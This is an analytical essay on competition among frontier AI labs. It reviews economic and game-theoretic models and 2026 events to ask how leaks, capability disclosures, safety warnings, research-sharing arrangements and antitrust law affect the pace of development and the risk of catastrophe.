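Fast leaks might weaken the reward for speed without any agreement to publish. Gan doesn't model leaks, but they could plausibly lower κ, because a rival that soon had the leader's method could still win customers before the contest was decided. If κ were half as large, three racing labs would use 8% of their compute for capability research instead of 50%, take 29 months instead of 18, and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. Halving the prize relative to the industry's total value would have almost the same effect.

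That result depends on labs competing for a single prize at the end. If they compete for a long series of improvements instead, quick leaks make each lead worth less but also force labs to renew their leads more often.

Commercial leads in AI are already short. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in its first year. Rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of the lost share.

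These figures probably overstate the pressure on labs. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, while large companies with their own contracts tend to switch more slowly. The market was also growing so quickly that the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. Although individual models lose their share quickly, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over to its next models loses only about 40 to 50% of its value a year. Private methods are presumably part of that capability, so a secret could remain valuable through several generations.

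### Renewing the lead more often

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) showed that easier copying can speed up an industry's progress even while it makes each firm try less hard. In the model, two firms compete in each industry, and a firm that falls behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Its hazard rate for catching up is x + h, where x comes from its own research and h from free imitation.

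In the simplest version, a firm can be only one step ahead, and the leader does no research until its rival catches up. Suppose a leader earns 1.3 a year, a follower earns nothing, and each earns 0.3 when they are level. A firm pays x²/2 a year for a hazard rate of x, and the discount rate is 10% a year. With these illustrative numbers, the model's equations give the following results.

| Average wait for a free copy | Research hazard rate of each firm when level | Time the firms spend level | New advances per year | Research successes that only match the rival |
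|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free copying | 1.32 | 20% | 0.53 | 50% |
| 12 months | 0.69 | 48% | 0.66 | 18% |
| 6 months | 0.43 | 71% | 0.62 | 7% |
| 1 month | 0.08 | 99% | 0.16 | Under 1% |

Without free copying, level firms try hardest, but half of all research successes only repeat what the rival has already done. When copying takes a year on average, each level firm tries about half as hard. But the firms are level more than twice as often, and more of their research goes into new advances, so the industry moves faster. When copying takes only a month, a lead is worth so little that both firms nearly stop doing research.

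The same pattern appears in most versions of the model, including those where a firm can build up a lead of many steps. A little imitation speeds up growth and a lot slows it, with growth approaching zero as copying becomes immediate. The main exception is when customers see the two firms' products as nearly identical, in which case even a little imitation can slow growth. AI models are fairly close substitutes for many customers, so the exception may apply to some parts of the market.

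Leaks could also make a dominant firm work harder. Aghion and colleagues mention a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which new technology spreads from one large firm to many small competitors, and faster spread sometimes makes the large firm innovate more quickly to stay ahead of them. A leading AI lab with several open-weight developers a few months behind is in a similar position.

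For AI, the effect of leaks probably depends on whether labs expect one decisive lead or a series of temporary ones. If they expect whoever is ahead at a particular moment to keep control of the industry, a leak before that moment weakens the reward for speed, as in Gan's model with a smaller κ. If they expect the competition to continue, leaks at the recent pace of four to seven months could keep the labs closer together and make them compete for the lead more often. Neither model includes both a repeated contest for customers and a shared danger of catastrophe, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

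Fast copying can also encourage a different kind of secrecy. When Aghion and colleagues let firms hold back inventions that rivals could learn from, firms at least two steps ahead sometimes did so. An AI lab could do the same by using its best model internally and selling a weaker one. This would protect the method but leave its rivals unsure how far ahead it was.

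## How uncertainty about rivals' progress changes the pace

A lab that doesn't know how its rivals are doing has to guess how fast it needs to go. Formal models support the view that news of rivals' progress could reassure the lab, but also the view that it could alarm it. The effect depends largely on whether the news is about how capable a rival is or about whether that rival has stopped. In all of these models, the labs' methods stay secret.

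### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a model of a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Later modellers have built on it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

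Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0.5 values a rival's success half as much as its own.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.3. The second team would accept almost any risk to win, so it could overtake the leader if the leader chose a safety level above 0.3. At 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. In general, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity.

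If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are cautious because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

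| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if they know only their own | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition, but it is hard to apply to frontier labs. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption because AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. But a lab that now tests its models every week knows a good deal about its own capability, so the more useful comparison is between the last two columns, where publicity can help or harm.

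Making capabilities public does the most harm when teams are hostile and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In a two-team race with private capabilities, the winner can be dangerous only if both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the winner can be dangerous even when both teams are strong, as long as they are close in capability. As μ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, grows, the chance that both teams are weak therefore falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

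Adding competitors makes a close race more likely. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

### How much a small lead decides

In that race, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their model has two countries racing for a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the countries' scores, the first country wins with probability

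e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A country ahead by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65% chance when m is 6. When m is 50, it is almost certain to win.

Public knowledge of capabilities is safer when luck plays a larger part in the race. In an example with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, it is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above about 6, where luck matters less. Close rivals who know they are close have the most to gain from cutting corners, so they also have the most reason to stop when cutting corners no longer wins the race. A weak country that can't see its rival changes its behaviour less. Publicity adds little risk in this example even when luck hardly matters, because as m grows without limit, the risk approaches about 49.5% whether capabilities are public or private.

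Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one and low decisiveness when researchers are still looking for something that works. By that reasoning, publishing test scores would be more dangerous while AI labs are scaling up a familiar kind of model than while they are searching for a new one.

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, apparently hoping to discourage the United States. American officials couldn't check the claim, believed they were far behind and built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

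Sputnik, launched the same year, was a real and visible success by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without prompting its rivals to follow. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. The Cold War also gave both superpowers many other reasons to hurry.

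### Seeing a rival stop

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable view of openness in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they can't restart. Developing the technology risks a disaster, with a hazard rate that depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Using it adds no risk, so once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning.

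Eventually the hazard exceeds the rate at which further development would raise a firm's profit, and from then on each firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will too, because a firm left racing alone would gain too little from continuing. They may still go further than a monopolist would, because competition makes each improvement worth more.

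News of a stop can also arrive late. In the model, the delay is random, with a detection rate of ω and an average of 1/ω. Until the rival finds out, it keeps racing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the risk of disaster continues. If detection is too slow, neither firm would gain by stopping alone, so racing forever, which makes disaster certain, becomes an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a discount rate of 0.1 and a disaster hazard of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, while its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. If these are yearly rates, racing forever is worth 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, stopping while the rival races on forever is worth 0.7 years, and both stopping at once is worth 10 years.

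The firms gain so much from stopping together that the race can end even when detection is very slow. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection delay is longer than 15 years, and even then the firms could stop together instead. With shorter delays, the race ends in every equilibrium, although each firm may hold out for a while, hoping the other will stop first. But the 15-year threshold depends on a 63% chance of disaster within a year and on each firm being certain that its rival will respond to the news.

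### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm uncertain about whether its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. They define trust as a firm's belief that its rival is not this type. A rational lab would also keep going if its leaders saw no danger.

The effect of faster detection depends on how the firms try to cooperate. If they plan to stop on the same day, either could keep going a little longer, until it sees that the other has stopped. Faster detection reduces the downside of this precaution, and if both firms take it, neither stops. If one firm instead stops first and hopes the other will follow, faster detection helps because a willing rival follows sooner.

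In the same example, with a trust level of about 8%, the outcome changes twice as detection improves.

| Average delay in learning of a stop | What two rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| Over 2.3 years | Stop together at once, or race forever |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Only race forever |
| Under 7 months | Stop, because stopping first can be worthwhile, though they may still race forever |

The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 38% if the average detection delay falls to one month, and at most 30% if detection is instant.

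By the example's formulas, the harmful middle range exists only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at between about 7% and 12%. Above that, faster detection doesn't bring the firms into the range where they can only race. Below about 5%, no detection is fast enough to prevent endless racing. These percentages are low because disaster is so likely that even a small chance of a joint stop is valuable. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the 5% minimum would rise to about 13%.

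At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements from the heads of two frontier labs should raise trust, but they are easy to make, and a lab that intended to keep going could make them as well.

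### Changing speed and hiding capabilities

Real labs can slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this by letting firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. In the model, safety work advances at a fixed fraction of the maximum speed, and there is no danger while the most advanced firm is level with or behind safety work. Once that firm gets ahead, the hazard grows with the distance, and a pause removes the danger only when safety work catches up.

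If the hazard is low, Fudenberg and Koh find only one equilibrium, in which both firms race. If it is high, both "pace" themselves. Firms that are level then advance only as fast as safety work does, while a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. If the hazard is intermediate, either outcome is possible and can be sustained by each firm's expectation of what the other will do. These results assume that firms respond only to current positions. If firms can also respond to past behaviour, more outcomes are possible, but they can still always race if the risk is low enough.

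Two firms may fail to pace even if both want to. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 25% a year if they race and 12.5% if they pace, advancing at half speed alongside safety work. If they start level with safety work, both would be better off pacing if racing carried a constant hazard above 12.5% a year. But one firm might still do better by racing while its rival paced.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by advancing only as fast as safety work does. In Gan's contest model, by contrast, more productive safety research led labs to race faster. Gan's labs can trade the extra safety for speed, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms remain in danger whenever they get ahead of safety work.

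Firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they cannot see each other's progress. If that pace is half the maximum speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond.

In the model, a hidden capability brings no profit or danger until the firm deploys it. But an AI lab can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, and that system could cause harm inside the company. The temptation to race in secret and the danger of doing so may therefore both be greater than in the model.

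### Why the models disagree

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn about each other's ability, but each chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others' choices. A team that discovers a close rival can't offer to be safer if the rival does the same, so it can only use the information to work out how much risk it needs to take. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what their rivals are doing and can react, which makes restraint worthwhile.

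The payoffs also differ. A losing team in the earlier model gets at most a share of the benefit from another team's AI, and nothing if enmity is 1, while a firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* keeps selling what it has built. The two firms also know that they start level, so neither can discover that its rival is closer than it thought, which is the discovery that causes trouble in the earlier model.

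Both results could therefore be true of AI labs. Two labs might cut their safety tests short if a public ranking showed them almost level, but one might stop training if it had proof that the other had stopped. Some disclosures give both kinds of information. A score published every month shows where a lab stands and, after a few months, whether it has slowed down.

Neither kind of model fits a lab that is unsure of both. When a rival goes quiet, such a lab might not know whether the rival has paused, failed or decided to keep its best AI system secret.

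### Safety warnings that provoke pursuit

A lab may reveal progress when it means only to warn people. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts with a case from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic was warning software maintainers to start fixing their code, but competitors also learned that it had a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

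In Ding's model, one lab finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident, and it contains no methods or test scores. But advanced labs find such dangers more often, so a rival that sees the warning suspects that the sender has made progress. The rival then decides whether to make its next investment sooner, which would make an accident more likely.

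Advanced labs have more to lose when a rival chases them, so they publish warnings less often. Their silence protects the labs that do publish, because the rival knows that a warning is less likely to have come from one of the most advanced labs. If the rival chased after every warning, so few advanced labs would publish that chasing would no longer be worthwhile, but if it never chased, advanced labs would publish freely and chasing would become worthwhile again. Over a wide range of conditions, the equilibrium is for the rival to chase some of the time.

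In one numerical case, 70% of labs that find a danger are advanced. A rival gains 4 by chasing an advanced lab and loses 6 by chasing any other lab, so it breaks even on chasing if 60% of warnings come from advanced labs. Publishing a warning is worth 4 to a lab, before subtracting its losses from verification and from being chased. Among labs with evidence of danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish, so exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced labs. Rivals respond to 61% of warnings by chasing the lab that published them.

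These warnings slightly reduce the overall chance of an accident, by 0.024 percentage points from 3.6%. In this case, much of a warning's value to its sender comes from an outside reward, such as a subsidy. If a larger reward raises that value from 4 to 7, more labs publish, but rivals chase after every warning and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 percentage points.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk if labs get no outside reward for them. The lab would also suffer in an accident, so it has no incentive to publish a warning that does more harm than good. This result is less reassuring if labs gain publicity or customers from warnings, as the "marketing" complaint implies. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings cuts the chance of a chase after each public warning from 61% to 8%. Advanced labs can then report more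 quietly, although the confidential channel reaches fewer defenders.

The April announcement is an imperfect example of the model because Anthropic published test results along with its warning. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme a week later, but that programme had been running since February. Ding acknowledges that the public record can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

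### Leads that discourage pursuit

News of progress can also make a rival give up. Suppose a lab would have to spend 3 units to compete for a prize worth 10. If the lab learns that the leader is only slightly ahead and that its own chance of winning is 50%, it would gain 2 units on average by competing. If it learns that the leader is far ahead and that its own chance is only 20%, it would lose 1 unit on average.

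In Ding's model, rivals speed up because they can still catch the leading lab. If the lead were too large to overcome, evidence of progress would discourage them, and advanced labs would have more reason to disclose it rather than less. Ding cites two other 2026 working papers on this kind of deterrence. Kocourek and Kováč work out when a firm in a patent race can discourage a competitor by revealing its progress. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show rivals both that a project is feasible and that the leading firm has widened its lead. In their model, firms disclose a milestone when the wider lead discourages rivals more than the news of feasibility encourages them.

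A lab that wants to deter rivals therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and rivals have a reason to doubt it. Exaggeration can also fail when rivals believe it, as when the United States believed Khrushchev's boast and sped up. AI labs are also less likely to be discouraged, because they compete for a long series of improvements and recent gaps of four to seven months look small enough to close.

### A rumour about fluid equations

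In the clearest recorded case of a lab starting work because of news about others' progress, the news was a rumour about mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute set up prizes for seven problems, including whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the seven, and began working on all the open ones that day.

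The successful group had roughly 10,000 AI agents working at once. They found a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another 17 hours of work put it into a form that a computer could check. The Navier–Stokes work alone used about 130 billion output tokens.

The rumour was wrong. OpenAI later realised it was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a version of a related problem, the Euler equations, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them about a joint announcement. Its agents had solved the Euler problem without an outside force, so OpenAI's effort produced new results and did not just repeat the pair's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before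 it was public.

OpenAI says it started because of the rumours and a leap in the performance of a new model it had been training since 28 August. The model alone might have led it to start a few days or weeks later. According to Buckmaster, as reported by Scientific American, OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and turned to the version with an outside force after hearing about the pair's work. If so, the rumour redirected an existing project.

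The case also doesn't show how often rumours have this effect, because people don't publish accounts of the rumours they ignored. It is hard to separate the effect of the fear of being beaten from the effect of the hint that a solution existed.

Research groups can finish the same work at nearly the same time without any news of each other's progress. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two groups that heard the same question about quantum cryptography at a talk in Berkeley. Without knowing about each other, both gave it to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and they submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart. Someone who saw only the dates might have concluded that one group was trying to catch up with the other. The groups had still duplicated each other's work, and they have discussed merging their papers.

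Commenting on the Navier–Stokes episode, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a huge AI effort before the original project has reached its potential (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers might respond by no longer sharing promising directions, which Tao said would do lasting damage to the field. This is a prediction, and one episode can't show whether mathematicians have become more secretive. If they did, more of them would work on the same problem without knowing it, as the two cryptography groups did.

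### Publishing a score without a method

Two labs have since published a measure of progress that reveals little about how they achieved it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the company's pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from the figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A rival could learn that OpenAI was speeding up, but not which data or training settings were responsible.

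Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's leaders had meanwhile proposed using the measure to set shared limits on AI capabilities. Anthropic was replying to that proposal, so the timing doesn't show that one lab was reacting to the other's progress. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan objected that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

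Figures like these could have any of the effects in the models. Labs that find they are level might cut corners, a lab that finds itself far behind might give up, and labs that want to slow down together might use a flat line as evidence that a rival has slowed. For that last use, outsiders need to be able to check the figures, because rivals have to take a lab's word for the result if it scores its own models on its own private code.

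## Ways of sharing research and what each does to the race

A lab that publishes only a score keeps its methods secret. Labs could also share the research itself, either a little of it with a few rivals or nearly all of it with everyone. The table gives the likely effects of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What labs share, with whom and when | Duplicated research | Pace | Safety | Reward for a lead |
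|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety results only | Attacks, dangerous abilities and protections, with chosen rivals, as labs find them | Less repeated safety work | Little change | Better protections | Little change |
| Joint research venture | Results of agreed projects, with members, as they arrive | Less on those projects | Depends on budgets | Better if the venture covers safety | Smaller for shared methods |
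| Merged project | Everything, within one staff, at once | Little between former rivals | Slower if outsiders are far behind | More time, fewer independent checks | None among the partners |
| Publication of nearly everything | Code, experiments and methods, with everyone, at once | Least of all | Slower only if labs cut their research enough | More outside checks, more help for reckless developers | Small |

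### When cooperating firms do more research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. A share β of each firm's research leaks to the other, so if one firm does x₁ of research and its rival does x₂, the first firm's unit cost falls by x₁ + βx₂. The paper compares firms that set their research budgets separately with firms that set them together but still compete for sales.

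Firms that set research budgets together do more research than they would separately if β is above one half, and less if it is below. An extra unit of research lowers a firm's own cost by 1, which helps it take customers from its rival, but it also lowers the rival's cost by β, which helps the rival keep them. The net effect on the rival's sales is proportional to 2β − 1, so research helps the rival only if more than half of it leaks. Firms that decide together take this effect into account when they set their budgets.

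For example, suppose the keenest customer would pay 10 more than the product costs to make, each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1, and x units of research cost x². The model's equations then give the following results for each firm.

| Share of research that leaks | Spending, separate budgets | Fall in unit cost | Spending, joint budgets | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
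| Half | 4.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| All | 2.0 | 2.9 | 16.0 | 8.0 |

With separate budgets, full sharing lowers the firms' costs by the same amount as full secrecy, for a quarter of the money. Each firm does half as much research and gets the other half from its rival. In this example, sharing would therefore save money but not speed up progress, unless the firms also agreed to spend more.

The model does not include a prize for being first or danger to bystanders. AI labs that shared everything and set budgets together might use their control over spending to slow down if they believed that fast progress endangered them all, but labs that cared only about profit could use it to go faster.

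### The American chip consortium

In 1987, when Japanese companies were overtaking them, 14 American semiconductor companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing. The US government contributed $100 million a year, about half the budget. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies. They estimated that joining led members to cut their total research spending by about 9%.

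The two economists had considered that companies might have used the consortium either to commit each other to research that benefits everyone, which should have raised spending, or to avoid repeating each other's work, which should have lowered it. The drop fits the second explanation and suggests the subsidy did not produce extra research spending. It doesn't show whether members discovered more or less, since they could have learned just as much from a smaller budget.

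A cut of that size could matter for AI. In the earlier example with one large lab and two small ones, when half the research was already leaking, an 8% cut at every lab was enough to cancel the large lab's whole gain from full sharing. A similar consortium could therefore save the leading lab money without making it faster.

SEMATECH's members were also reluctant to share their own manufacturing secrets. The consortium soon shifted much of its work to helping the chip-making equipment suppliers that sold to all its members. AI labs might make the same choice and jointly develop security tools or safety tests while keeping their training recipes private. That would leave most duplicated capability research in place.

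### When sharing doesn't change who wins

Scientists share much more of their work than companies do, even though they compete to be first. The philosopher Michael Strevens explained this with a model in which two groups pursue the same discovery, and each has some chance of making it if given enough time. He calculated each group's chance of being first in the cases where both would eventually succeed.

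Sharing leaves that chance unchanged if it brings both groups forward by the same number of months, speeds both up by the same factor, or makes each likelier to succeed eventually without affecting how long success takes. Both groups then gain, and neither gives up its place in the race. Each would still do best by reading its rival's results and hiding its own, so they need an agreement or a strong custom to ensure that both share.

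The result fails when sharing helps one lab more than the other. Suppose a strong lab has a hazard rate of 1 discovery a year and a weak lab has a rate of 0.2. The strong lab comes first 83% of the time, and still would if sharing doubled both rates. But if each lab gained half of the other's original rate, their rates would be 1.1 and 0.7, and the strong lab would come first only 61% of the time. The strong lab would rather keep its work secret, and the weak lab would then have no reason to share either.

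Labs of similar strength should find it easier to agree, but only if they see themselves as similar. The people who run a leading lab may well believe they are ahead.

Another philosopher, Remco Heesen, modelled projects with several publishable stages. A scientist who publishes a stage gets credit for it but helps rivals with the next one. Publishing each stage immediately is the best choice if early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones. AI labs earn most of their money from selling the finished model, so they have much less reason to publish earlier stages.

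Judging from both models, safety results seem the easiest to share. A better way to detect attacks on an AI system rarely changes which lab finishes first, and every lab benefits from fewer accidents. The exceptions are safety techniques that also make AI systems more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A lab might call such a technique a capability secret and keep it to itself.

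### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six companies already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement covering three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- **Vulnerabilities:** ways to get past a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data.
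- **Threats:** attempts to break into models or tamper with them, and clues to who is responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

None of the three covers ordinary training methods, so the agreement does little to reduce duplicated capability research or the reward for being ahead. It can reduce repeated safety work, because a lab that learns of a new attack from a rival can block it without having to discover it independently.

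The third kind of information also includes some news of progress, so a warning could prompt a rival to speed up, as in Ding's model. The confidential channel in that model went to defenders, but the Forum's goes to the lab's closest competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year later, reports that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of attacks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking questions that can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. But the update doesn't disclose how many reports members shared, how quickly they arrived or what any company changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how much duplicated work the agreement has prevented.

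The Forum also helps pay for research that all its members can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) reports more than $10 million for outside safety research, including a test of how much models know about practical virology. This is small compared with the labs' own budgets. Anthropic alone spent about 400 times as much on training its models in 2025.

The Forum's membership also has gaps. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any start-up belongs to it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. A wider group would protect more models, but each new member might also leak or misuse a description of an unfixed flaw.

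Labs can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the models were already public, so the tests could not stop a dangerous release. But they gave each lab an independent check without revealing how either had trained its models.

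### What competition law allows

American antitrust law limits some kinds of cooperation more than others. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output almost automatically. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Exchanging safety tests would probably fall under the rule of reason, but courts could see an agreement to delay new models as a restriction on output.

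Felstead applies this to four ways of pausing development after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, taken from earlier work by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| How labs come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| Labs sign a contract to pause together | Considerable |
| Labs each promise a shared auditor to pause when any of them fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor helps |
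| A law requires them to pause | None |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm can stop first in the hope that its rival will see this and follow. This carries little legal risk as long as the firms have no hidden understanding. Lawfare reports that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Turning such a statement into a contract would be legally riskier than acting on it unilaterally.

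Uncertainty about the law may prevent lawful cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). A company can ask either agency about a specific plan, but Just Security says the answer often takes months.

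The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation but weren't sure how much they could lawfully share. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

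A Just Security article calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, but its writers helped develop a bill that would remove them. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would let companies share information about listed dangers, including distillation by China and AI systems that escape control. Companies could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first notified the Justice Department. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for safety alone, and a company receiving information would need controls to limit its use for other purposes.

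The bill would protect agreements to slow down but not general exchanges of training methods. It could therefore reduce racing while leaving most duplicated capability research in place. It would also keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so the public might not learn why a company had delayed a model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. Within days, AI users in Florida and California sued the three companies and SpaceX, claiming that they had illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With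 Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

Officials have been sceptical of a special antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Labs that slowed down together could protect their positions, since each would face less pressure to replace its current models.

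Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets courts excuse harm to competition because of a benefit to safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs already have several lawful ways to do joint safety work.

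Fear of antitrust cases may keep labs from making joint plans, such as a shared pause, but it explains much less of their secrecy. A lab that decides by itself to publish a safety technique or training method makes no agreement with a competitor, so antitrust law is a poor reason to leave safety research unpublished.

### A single merged project

Labs could go beyond sharing and combine their work. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

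Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or specify who would judge its chances. The other lab would also have to accept the help. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but agreeing to help a rival while withdrawing its own product might break antitrust law. Other labs therefore can't rely much on the promise when deciding how fast to go.

The main argument for a merger is that it ends the contest between the partners. Staff could also see every past experiment, including failures, and safety researchers could study every model. In Gan's model, a single lab would accept a month's delay if V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule. In the earlier patent-race example, a planner running both labs took about nine months to make a discovery that the rivals would have made in under two.

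Those results assume that nobody else is in the race. If American labs merged while a Chinese programme was a few months behind, the merger could speed up the leader instead of slowing it. The merged project might still hurry, and it would have all the partners' chips and methods. Three equal labs that had been leaking half their research would discover methods about 22% faster with full sharing and unchanged budgets.

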